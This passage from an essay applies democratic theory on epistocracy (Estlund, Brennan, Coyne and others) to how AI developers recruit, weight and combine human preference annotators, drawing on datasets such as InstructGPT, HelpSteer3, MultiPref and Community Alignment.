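Estlund applies the demographic objection to the claim that victims of injustice have special insight into justice, as well as to formal education, since whatever gives victims the insight might also damage their judgment in other ways. The same doubt applies to the argument that members of a targeted group are the best judges of hate speech if that argument rests on their experience, but not if it rests on their stake in the outcome.

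### Replies to Estlund

Caplan answered in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too. If a panel of economists stops the majority from imposing a tariff, it protects consumers from the majority's orders. He writes that if it is arrogant to give people orders because you know better, it is more arrogant to do so when you don't. This shows that majority rule also needs a justification, but it doesn't show that the economists' power is justified.

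Jason Brennan makes a related argument that people subject to a decision are owed a competent one. He reasons that just as a defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence, citizens shouldn't have to accept the choices of ignorant or irrational voters. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his answer to Estlund, that the fallacy is to treat expertise as sufficient reason for power. Brennan can avoid this fallacy because he argues for taking power away from the incompetent, which doesn't require anyone to have a right to rule.

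His argument works better for removing annotators than for giving experts extra votes. Users have good reason to object if the people who shaped a model's medical advice hadn't read the responses or had basic facts wrong. But an annotator who understands the treatment and prefers comfort to a longer life isn't incompetent just because an ethicist has read more on the subject.

Lippert-Rasmussen attacks the demographic objection by arguing that the educated might turn out to be less prejudiced than everyone else, which would strengthen the case for Mill's proposal. If surveys showed this, citizens who knew about them would have no reasonable ground for doubting it. Estlund could still appeal to biases that nobody has thought of, but the majority might just as well have such biases. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that an objection that applies equally to every voting system can't count against only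 one of them.

He is right that unknown biases don't favour equal votes. Estlund partly anticipates this by saying that equal votes can't rest on claims about who judges better and would need another basis, such as fairness or equal respect. Discovering that the majority is biased wouldn't undermine such a defence. But then fairness supports equal votes, and hidden biases are only a reason to doubt one argument for unequal ones.

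Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks that Estlund ignores milder forms of epistocracy. Judges could have extra votes on criminal justice and teachers on education, so many people would have more say on some subjects and less on others. Estlund's own requirement also allows some inequality. It would let a few decent people rule if nearly all citizens were Nazis, because Nazi objections don't count as reasonable. Developers do something similar when they refuse to count an annotator's preference for racist abuse.

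### What the doctor knows

It seems natural to give annotators extra votes by subject, so that doctors count more on medical prompts and programmers count more on code. This would be reasonable for most comparisons of code, since users largely agree that they want the code to work. Medical prompts more often combine facts with values, as the question about chemotherapy does.

Thomas Christiano has described a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of their society and experts choose the means. Under this division, the doctor would decide which response is right about survival and side effects, and all five annotators would have an equal say on what to aim for. That is a sensible starting point, but aims and means aren't always separate. The doctor has watched patients go through the treatment, so she may understand what the extra months are like, which the others have to guess,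 and that understanding may affect how much the months seem worth to her.

An expert's experience is a reason to listen to her, but it is selective. A cancer doctor mostly sees people who chose treatment, and a hospice nurse mostly sees people who have stopped. If both had extra votes, the model's advice could depend on how many of each the developer happened to hire. Balancing the experts by age and sex wouldn't correct this. A developer is better placed than Mill to check whether experts and ordinary annotators differ, because it can ask both groups to judge the same value questions after reading the same facts. The results wouldn't show which group was right.

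A doctor's expertise gives her more say on what a treatment does, but not by itself on whether length of life matters more than comfort.

### Informing the other annotators

The other annotators' ignorance is still a problem. If they think the treatment adds two years when it adds three months, their votes don't show what they would want if they knew the truth. The developer can reduce their influence or give them the information. Estlund observes that ordinary citizens could improve a wise elite's decisions by talking to it, without having any votes. Experts can likewise improve other people's decisions without having extra votes.

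The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose the five annotators want different things, each has a stake of 1, and either response is equally likely to suit any of them. The doctor picks the response that suits her 90% of the time because she knows what the treatment involves. The other four pick the one that suits them only 60% of the time. The weights for people with separate interests are then 0.8 for the doctor and 0.2 for each of the others. The table shows each person's average gain from the winning response compared with the losing one, if the doctor's vote breaks ties.

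| | Doctor | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, others uninformed | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.60 |
| Weighted votes, others uninformed | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal votes, everyone informed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

Weighting raises the total, but only the doctor benefits. Even if the other four all agree, they can only tie with her, so the result always follows her vote and serves them no better than a coin toss would. If the developer instead explains the treatment so well that they too choose correctly for themselves 90% of the time, the total nearly doubles. Explaining the treatment is better than weighting once it raises their figure from 60% to about 67%.

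However, the way information is worded can affect how people vote. In the disaster experiment, a change of wording raised the share of non-philosophers who chose the risky programme from 43% to 83%. A doctor who writes that a treatment "keeps one in four patients alive for a year" may get different votes from one who writes that three in four die within the year. A doctor could influence the outcome more through wording than through a few extra votes, and the influence would be harder to see. The developer can reduce this risk by giving both the survival and death figures and by asking experts who disagree about treatment to approve the same text.

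Explanations also take time to read and write, and some annotators will skip them. A short test on the facts can show who understood them, and it is fair to leave out the votes of annotators who fail. When the facts are too complicated to explain in a few paragraphs, the developer can first have experts correct or discard inaccurate responses, then ask a wider group to choose among those that remain.

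### Annotators and political authority

Estlund's requirement concerns authority and coercion, but annotators don't govern anybody. A government can fine or imprison people who disobey it, while a user who dislikes a chatbot's advice can ignore it or try another one. So a developer may not have to justify its weights to every reasonable person, just as the publisher of a medical handbook doesn't have to let readers vote on who writes it.

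This removes the expert/boss objection in many cases, but it doesn't give a reason to weight experts more heavily. Moral experts are still hard to identify, and an expert pool may still have its own biases. These problems remain because they concern whether expert weights would produce better answers. Brennan's argument is also somewhat weaker here, since it depends on decisions that people can't escape.

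Lippert-Rasmussen's own argument against epistocracy applies less well to annotation. He thinks people may put more effort into carrying out a decision if they had a part in making it, so a slightly worse choice by everyone can have better results than the best choice by experts. Users have no part in annotation, and most know nothing about the people who did it, so giving annotators equal votes is unlikely to make users more cooperative.

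The political arguments apply more strongly when people can't easily avoid a model. A patient whose hospital uses one to recommend treatment, or a claimant whose benefits office uses one to assess applications, may be unable to switch to another. Coyne also uses "authority" in a weaker sense, in which a representative group of annotators could give developers binding reasons without commanding anyone. A hospital that relied on its doctors' values to decide between longer life and comfort would owe its patients a justification beyond the doctors' greater medical knowledge.

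## What an annotator's judgment is used for

Suppose most annotators prefer a response that the developer's own researchers think is worse. The researchers could overrule the annotators, reconsider their own view because of the result, or accept the result while still disagreeing. Which reaction makes sense depends on why the developer asked the annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, each of which fits one of these reactions.

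### Extension, evidence and authority

In the role that Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. A researcher who thinks an annotator chose the wrong response can overrule the choice, because the designers' opinion is the standard. A good annotator in this role can predict what the designers would say.

When annotators supply evidence, they report on something that doesn't depend on the designers' opinion. If a pharmacist picks a different dose than a researcher expected, the researcher has a reason to reconsider, and Coyne thinks ignoring that reason would be irrational.

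Annotators with authority give the developer a reason to act even if their choice doesn't change anyone's mind. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority, but thinks a group could if it were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that annotators answer to the company that hired them. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that operate independently of them or even supervise them. The comparison holds only if the developer doesn't interfere with the annotators. If it discards any verdict it dislikes, it is treating their judgments as advice.

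Coyne distinguishes two roles for an annotator, who can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Each role affects how the developer collects the data.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which response fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Majority label |
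| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between annotators | Majority label |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who can predict others' views | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Share of annotators who chose each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

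On questions of fact, annotators can make the same mistake, so an answer key from a reference book, where there is one, is a better check than agreement among annotators.

Coyne also prefers a majority label to a proportion for facts, rightly arguing that the proportion can mislead. If five annotators with a competence of 0.9 split four to one, 80% of them favour the leading answer, but the probability that it is right is about 99.9%. If they split three to two, the share is 60% and the probability is 90%. But a majority label also loses information, because it records both answers as certain. Log-odds weights give the correct probability in each case.

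### Knowing what other people think

Questions about a community's reactions also have right answers. For example, a survey can establish whether most people find a lyric offensive. If 40% of a population would object, a random sample of 400 people gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. These people need no expertise, because each is only reporting their own reaction.

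The developer could instead ask a few people to predict the survey result. A radio editor who has dealt with listeners' complaints for years might do this well even if nothing offends her. The developer can test her predictions against past surveys and give them more weight if they are accurate. The extra weight applies only to her predictions about others, so her answer about what offends her personally counts the same as anyone else's.

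Coyne separates representative pools from diverse ones for a similar reason. A developer should use a representative pool, with each group included in proportion to its size, to learn what a community thinks. It needs a diverse pool to learn how a response might harm people, because outsiders may not foresee a harm that members of the affected group would notice at once. A group that makes up 1% of the population may therefore need far more than 1% of the places in that pool.

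### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators in 2022

Two early papers show how developers can mix these roles. They are historical examples rather than a guide to current practice.

OpenAI screened candidate annotators for InstructGPT partly by their agreement with its researchers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers compared their own judgments with each candidate's when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses. They also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. They used soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, and made the final selection subjectively.

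A cutoff of 75% can exclude careful people with different tastes. In the earlier group of ten, annotators agreed with their own type 82% of the time and with the other type 56% of the time. If the researchers had preferred gentle answers, as type A did, type A candidates would have tended to pass and type B candidates to fail, although both types were equally accurate about doses.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and cites a passage in which the researchers write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences. In the InstructGPT paper, the researchers' preferences are one of four influences on the model, along with the annotators' preferences, the prompts that customers sent, and the waitlist that determined who those customers were. The annotators also had to work out what the user who wrote each prompt wanted, which makes their judgments evidence about that user. The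 screening and the researchers' control over instructions fit extension, but other parts of the process don't.

The effect of the screening on the results is also unclear. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. This group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate. This suggests that the screened group's tastes were not unusual on the whole. But nearly everyone may prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't, so the comparison is weak evidence about contested questions.

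Anthropic, by contrast, selected annotators mainly for the quality of their conversations, not for agreement with its researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, and hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. The researchers banned a few people for very poor work but otherwise reviewed only the most prolific workers. Coyne classifies this approach as evidence because the researchers were looking for people with good judgment.

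The crowd was small, however. Roughly 20 people produced 80% of the data, which made the pool equivalent to at most about 31 equally busy annotators. Their choices were also weak evidence about facts. Bai and colleagues didn't expect annotators to do much fact-checking and found that they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The crowdworkers were based in the US and weren't a representative sample of any public. Their choices are best understood as evidence of what these particular people found helpful.

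### When annotators answer different questions

An annotator asked to choose the more helpful response could pick the one they would rather receive, the one most users would want, or the one they think the company would prefer. If annotators use different criteria, their combined choices may not measure any of these preferences.

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this difficulty for elections in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024), a short summary of the article, gives his example. Some voters vote for their own interest, and others for what they believe is the common good. Option A wins with 52% of the vote, although it benefits only a minority and only 20% of the population think it serves the common good. The figures imply that 40% of voters benefit from A and all vote for it. The other 60% benefit from B but vote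 for the common good, and a fifth of them, or 12% of all voters, think A serves it.

The same could happen with the gentle and blunt warnings about an overdose. Suppose 40% of annotators would rather receive the gentle warning, and 20% think it is better for users in general.

| What annotators report | Share who choose gentle | Response with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports their own preference | 40% | Blunt, by 0.41 |
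| Everyone judges what is best for users | 20% | Blunt, by 1.39 |
| Those who like gentle answers report their own preference, and the rest judge what is best for users | 52% | Gentle, by 0.08 |

If all the annotators had answered the same question, the data would have favoured the blunt warning, whichever question it was. With the penalty strength from the first painkiller example, a model trained on the mixed data would give the gentle warning 69% of the time, compared with about 2% for a model trained on everyone's own preference.

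This reversal requires a coincidence, because the people who want A must also be the ones who vote for what they themselves want. If annotators' motives were unrelated to their preferences or beliefs, and half the annotators answered each question, the gentle warning would get 30% of the choices. The blunt one would still win, but 30% is neither the share who want a gentle warning nor the share who think it is best. The developer couldn't tell this from the choices, because a population in which 30% of people like gentle warnings would produce the same data.

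It helps to give clearer instructions, such as "Which response would you rather receive?" or "Which response would be better for most users?" The developer can also ask both questions and record the answers separately. But *Voting and Democracy* (1995), by Thomas Christiano, distinguishes what people aim at when they vote from what they ought to aim at, and annotators may likewise ignore the instruction. To check, the developer can give some annotators both questions along with the usual task and see which answers their usual choices match.

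### Fragmentation, self-defeat and misattribution

Coyne uses "fragmentation" to describe data in which unclear instructions have led annotators to take on different roles. He criticises OpenAI for telling annotators to ensure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying by whose standard. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations contain several standards. Annotators had to consider what the user intended, which output was more likely to harm someone and, in borderline cases, which output they would rather receive themselves. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. That is plausible, but measuring how much of the disagreement they cause would require an experiment with different instructions.

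Coyne calls a pipeline self-defeating when its parts work against each other. For example, a developer might recruit annotators to represent a community and then remove those who disagree with the developer's researchers. He finds a minor example in each of the 2022 papers, but neither example is convincing.

He thinks OpenAI was inconsistent because it selected annotators who agreed with its researchers but also asked which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. But he accepts elsewhere that designers may want annotators to judge by a standard other than their own preferences. Researchers who want to avoid offending groups they don't belong to need annotators who know what offends those groups. He also objects that Anthropic made annotators' judgments less independent by discussing hard cases with them in a Slack channel. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure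 fair pay and hear about problems.

Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of its pipeline doesn't match what the pipeline does. Coyne considers this especially serious because evidence and authority both let developers share responsibility, by saying that they trusted the experts or that the public decided. A company that had first removed everyone who disagreed with its staff would appear to share the blame for a decision it had made itself. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by writing that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than "human values".

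### A dose, a lyric, an election and a tone

Coyne applies his framework to four questions. The easiest is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. This question has a correct answer, and the designers have no special knowledge of it, so annotators should supply evidence. This agrees with the argument for competence weights and favours pharmacists over a cross-section of the public.

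He also treats offensiveness as a matter for evidence. For example, he thinks a community's standards determine whether it is offensive for a model to reproduce offensive words from popular songs, so the developer should find out what those standards are. But the developer first has to choose the community. Fans of a song, the group that a word insults, and the adult population could give three different answers, and even a perfectly representative sample of one group would not show which group matters.

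The third question is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that who won is an objective fact, but he assigns the decision to annotators with authority because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This is the least convincing of his four classifications. Joe Biden won, and annotators' votes can't change that. A representative group might reasonably decide how far a model should go into political arguments, but a refusal here can also suggest to the user that the result is in doubt. Someone who sees the refusal as misleading will treat the choice as a question of accuracy and want people with the relevant knowledge to make it. Coyne says that annotators' discretion can be limited, and a sensible limit would bar them from voting for a response that misleads people about an established fact.

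The last question is whether a model should sound excited or neutral. Here Coyne thinks developers can follow their own taste.

### The developer's claim to decide

Coyne bases this claim on property rights. Companies have a reputational interest in how their models talk to people, and perhaps a free-speech interest. No tone is objectively correct, and outsiders have no standing to demand a say. Annotators may know more than the developer about what customers like, so the developer can use their judgments as evidence, but it has no moral duty to consult them.

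If a chatbot has competitors, its developer can reasonably choose its tone without following annotators' votes, just as a newspaper adopts a house style without polling its readers. Counting annotators equally is the right way to learn what tone a population wants, but that doesn't oblige the developer to provide it.

The company's claim to decide the tone is weaker when tone has serious consequences. If a blunt warning would make a user stop taking tablets and a gentle one would not, the user has far more at stake than the company. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to stakes, the company's reputation would entitle it to some say in the decision, but not full control. In many other cases, one party's preference doesn't have to apply to everyone. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgments that must affect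 all users. If users can choose the tone, the developer's taste only determines the default.

Coyne thinks property rights also support extension on other matters, though less strongly. He adds that extension makes clear who is responsible when a model causes harm. But a developer can accept full responsibility and still rely on outside evidence, as a hospital does when it treats a patient based on a laboratory's results. Responsibility is therefore a reason for developers to be open about who made a decision, not to follow their own opinions. Coyne also warns that extension can be elitist and paternalistic, because it leaves decisions to a small group that nobody chose to make them.

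### Separating the questions in one comparison

Each of the four cases concerns one kind of question, but a single comparison often involves several. One response to the person who took too many tablets may be more accurate, while the other is kinder and closer to company policy. The annotator's choice doesn't show which of these differences determined it.

Coyne recommends collecting data on each quality separately, in the way that suits it. Pharmacists could judge accuracy, a representative sample could judge offensiveness, and people who know the company's style could judge tone. This costs more, but he cites research in which judgments on separate aspects worked better than overall ones.

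Both 2022 papers partly separated the qualities that annotators judged. OpenAI's annotators marked whether each response contained invented facts or harmful advice, but the reward model learned from their overall rankings. Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, so a developer can't assume that data on one will work for both.

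Sorting whole prompts by type misses much of the problem, though it would take less work. In the data for InstructGPT's reward model, annotators marked only 1.1% of training prompts as asking for a moral judgment and 7.7% as asking for opinions. A question about a painkiller would be in neither category, although the responses to it can differ in tone and in how much risk they accept.

### Who decides how the parts trade off

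A developer that collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness has to combine them. Anthropic's main dataset, which excludes a later batch about helpfulness alone, had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, so weighting each comparison equally gave helpfulness 69% of the total. That balance came from how much data of each kind the researchers had collected, and no annotator chose it. Bai and colleagues reported that the proportions mattered less for larger reward models, but a developer that wants a particular balance still has to set it deliberately.

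Adding up the evidence for each response leaves out how much each error matters. Suppose experts are 99.9% sure that response A gives the right year for a painkiller's release and response B gives the wrong one, but 60% sure that A's dose is more dangerous than B's. In log-odds, the year counts for 6.9 in favour of A and the dose for 0.41 in favour of B, so the total strongly favours A. Yet hardly anyone would accept a higher risk of poisoning to learn the right year. The experts' confidence has to be combined with a judgment about how bad each error would be, which is partly a question of values.

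Developers often decide in their instructions how annotators should rank competing criteria. During InstructGPT's training, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluations. An annotator comparing the same two responses could therefore prefer one under the training instructions and the other under the evaluation instructions, without changing their mind about either.

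Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves open how to resolve conflicts between qualities. He points out that any single reward already contains some weighting, and suggests applying his framework again, so that designers, evidence or a representative group could determine the balance. But this raises the same problem again, because someone must choose which of these to use. In practice, the developer makes that first choice.

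A developer could also make either response win, without changing any votes, by choosing how to classify the difference between them. In the original painkiller example, the response preferred by the two pharmacists wins if the developer classifies the difference as factual, and the one preferred by the other three annotators wins if the developer classifies it as a matter of taste.

The developer can limit this power by publishing its classifications before it collects any judgments and letting outsiders challenge them. For disputed cases, it can ask both experts and a representative sample. When both groups choose the same response, the classification doesn't affect which response wins, so the developer can focus on the comparisons where the groups disagree.

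## Choosing between expert pools and representative samples

Having both experts and a representative sample judge every disputed comparison would be expensive, and most projects recruit only one of the two. They usually choose by subject, with doctors for medicine, programmers for code, and a cross-section of the public for politics or morals, even though many medical prompts also raise questions about values.

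### What developers ask experts to do

Some experts write the standard a model has to meet. OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote criteria for a good response, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks which criteria a response meets.

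These criteria cover more than facts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify some of them as factual, procedural or normative (about what a response ought to do). A majority of the models labeled about 70% of these criteria normative, though agreement between the models was only moderate. A physician who writes that a response should send the user to an emergency department is deciding how cautious a model should be as well as what the symptoms might mean. HealthBench only measures models, so it affects a deployed model only if the developer uses the scores to train or select it.

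Clinicians had a more direct effect on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model should respond to people in distress. OpenAI put the resulting changes into ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company writes internal guides, which it calls taxonomies, to ideal behaviour in such conversations, and experts rated the model's responses.

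The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, on OpenAI's tests, the share of responses that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts related to suicide. These percentages measure compliance with OpenAI's rules, not the share of clinicians who would approve of the responses. The Star (2025) reported that the experts who rated responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so two clinicians would disagree about roughly one judgment in four. The rules had to take one side in many of those disagreements, and OpenAI made the final choice.

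Other experts do the same job as ordinary annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons for NVIDIA from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge languages other than English. The remaining 46% of comparisons were on general topics, and the requirements for annotators were less strict.

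Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three grades closest together, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the comparison if those three grades differed by more than 2 points. Suppose two annotators give −2 because they prefer a blunt response, and three give 2, 2 and 3 because they prefer a gentle one. The procedure drops both grades of −2, so the final label is 2 and doesn't reflect the disagreement.

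After this filtering, agreement measured by weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.89. Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment as well as the filtering, but the filtering may matter more. For NVIDIA's earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, weighted kappa was 0.88 for a filtered set of preferences, but 0.39 when *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included all the annotations. These two figures come from different rating tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable.

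Reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard benchmarks. The dataset is more than four times as large as its predecessor and covers harder prompts, so we can't attribute the gain to the specialist annotators alone. NVIDIA released the data for anyone to use, including commercially, which makes its effect on deployed models hard to trace.

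### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, one of the datasets on which Huang and colleagues tested RGPO, allows a more direct comparison because two experts and two crowdworkers judged every item. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items, counting a tie as a separate answer. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two pairs gave different answers 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

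Ordinary disagreement could produce a figure as large as 9.2% even if expertise had no effect. If all four annotators independently picked the better response 82% of the time and never marked a tie, the two pairs would contradict each other in about 9% of the cases where both were unanimous. Jha also compared the creators of MT-Bench, another benchmark, with experts who judged the same items. The two groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous, although both had expertise. A better test for MultiPref would be whether two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, contradict each other less often.

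The pools probably do differ somewhat. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates of the six models in MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and by a rough calculation chance would typically produce shifts about half that large. The order of the models stayed the same. But when Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed places 28% of the time, and he estimates that this would happen 86% of the time with ten models.

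A developer who only wants to know which of a few very different models people prefer may get the same answer from either pool. The choice matters more for training, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement between pools but did not train any. All three language models he tested as judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points in his main comparison and 2 to 4 in another. Replacing annotators with an AI judge may therefore favour one pool unintentionally.

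### Whether experts disagree about facts or values

A developer should find out what experts disagree about before giving them extra weight. More information or more experts may resolve a dispute about facts, but if the dispute is about values, adding experts will only give a more precise measure of what experts want.

HealthBench offers the largest body of evidence on doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

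Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that physicians' specialties mattered, although they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded.

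Missing information mattered more. In a separate group process, physicians had labelled some prompts as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as raising questions that medicine can't yet answer.

| Type of prompt | Cases in which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better-specified prompts could reduce disagreement, though these labels explain only about 3% of it. The middle row doesn't show that doctors agree about hard medical questions. The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, so two doctors who would treat the patient differently could still agree that the response admitted uncertainty.

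Disagreement over general prompts has more to do with taste. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators had conflicting preferences on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then examined 50 of these disagreements from each dataset and recorded every likely cause. Response length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while factual or other errors were a cause in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and the MultiPref disagreements involve crowdworkers as well as experts.

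A developer can separate disputes about facts from disputes about values by asking experts for their factual estimates before they choose a response. If two doctors both expect a treatment to add three months of life but choose different responses, they probably disagree about values. If one expects three months and the other a year, they disagree about a fact, and the developer should give them the same evidence and ask again.

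Experts can also be unsure of their own standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts from language technology research and the IT industry who scored business proposals on six qualities. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

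The study's main experiments tested how well a small language model could learn to predict each expert's exact scores. It was most accurate on technical validity, at 36%, and least accurate on innovativeness, at 4%. Lin and colleagues suggest that judgments are harder to learn when they concern values or need outside knowledge. But the model reached 34% on market size, which also seems to need outside knowledge. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right about 10% of the time, so the model may have been making a consistent error on innovativeness, such as scoring everything too high.

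A more useful result for developers is that giving the model the experts' own descriptions of their criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote these descriptions after scoring, so they may have been explaining their choices in hindsight. A developer who turns expert judgment into rules, as OpenAI did for mental health, should check that the experts still agree with the verdicts those rules give on new cases.

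### Recruiting samples of the public

The best-known attempts to include a wider public date from 2024. The PRISM dataset, whose repeated items revealed contradictory ratings, has 1,500 participants, but only 473 of them belong to the US and UK groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM keeps each person's ratings separate, so researchers must decide how to combine them. Each participant had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same item.

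In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers selected proposals with support across groups of voters who otherwise disagreed, and trained an experimental model to follow them. Anthropic later adopted one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. The public's votes had a small effect on a deployed product, although Anthropic decided which principle to adopt.

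OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants from its models. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. The survey changed the rules for deployed models, but users would notice only once OpenAI had trained a model to follow them. OpenAI chose which changes to make, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

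A global sample of 1,000 people can't represent individual countries. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the news site LLMBase, reports that the participants came from more than 50 countries of origin. That is an average of about 20 people per country, and a percentage from 20 people has a standard error of up to 11 points.

In later work with the same prompts, OpenAI let participants rate possible criteria for a good answer and write their own. Each person could say whether a response should meet or avoid a criterion, and how much they cared on a scale from 0 to 10. But participants couldn't see the criteria that others wrote, so nobody could win support for a new one.

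### The responses people can choose from

The same limit applies to ordinary comparisons, since annotators can only choose between the responses they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason.

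People differed widely within every country. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and the values in the models' responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four responses to a prompt in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Telling the model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised that share to 60%.

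Suppose many grieving users would like a reply that mentions their faith, but both responses in a comparison are secular. Even a perfectly representative sample of annotators could not express that preference by choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that this affects training, using prompts from PRISM and an AI judge that always favoured a particular set of values. Standard methods barely moved a model towards those values when the responses came from ordinary sampling, but with the more varied responses, models trained on the judge's choices beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time.

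The team used varied responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The dataset records each annotator's choices separately, and at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Ten people can reveal a disagreement but are too few to measure it well, because the standard error can be as large as 16 percentage points. Only 2,215 of the annotators belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so a developer who trains on the whole dataset loses some of that balance. Meta released the data for research, and the study's experiments didn't change a deployed assistant.

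### What the two kinds of pool cost

Reliable figures on cost are scarce. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. Community Alignment paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If the whole $500,000 went to annotators, it would pay for about 17,900 hours at the lower rate or 5,600 at the higher one.

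Those rates can illustrate when expertise is worth the price. Suppose an expert costs $90 an hour and answers factual questions correctly 90% of the time, while another annotator costs $28 and is right 60% of the time. By Berend and Kontorovich's measure of committee potential, the expert contributes about 22 times as much for 3.2 times the pay, or nearly 7 times as much per dollar. On a question of values, each person adds information only about their own wishes, and the same money hires fewer than a third as many experts as other annotators. An estimate based on the experts' answers would have a standard error about 1.8 times as large, and it would describe what experts want instead of what the public wants.

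Physicians may cost much more than $90 an hour, but their advantage on factual questions could still justify the expense. Hiring them to judge tone would be harder to justify, regardless of their rate.

### Routing, vetoes and separate rewards

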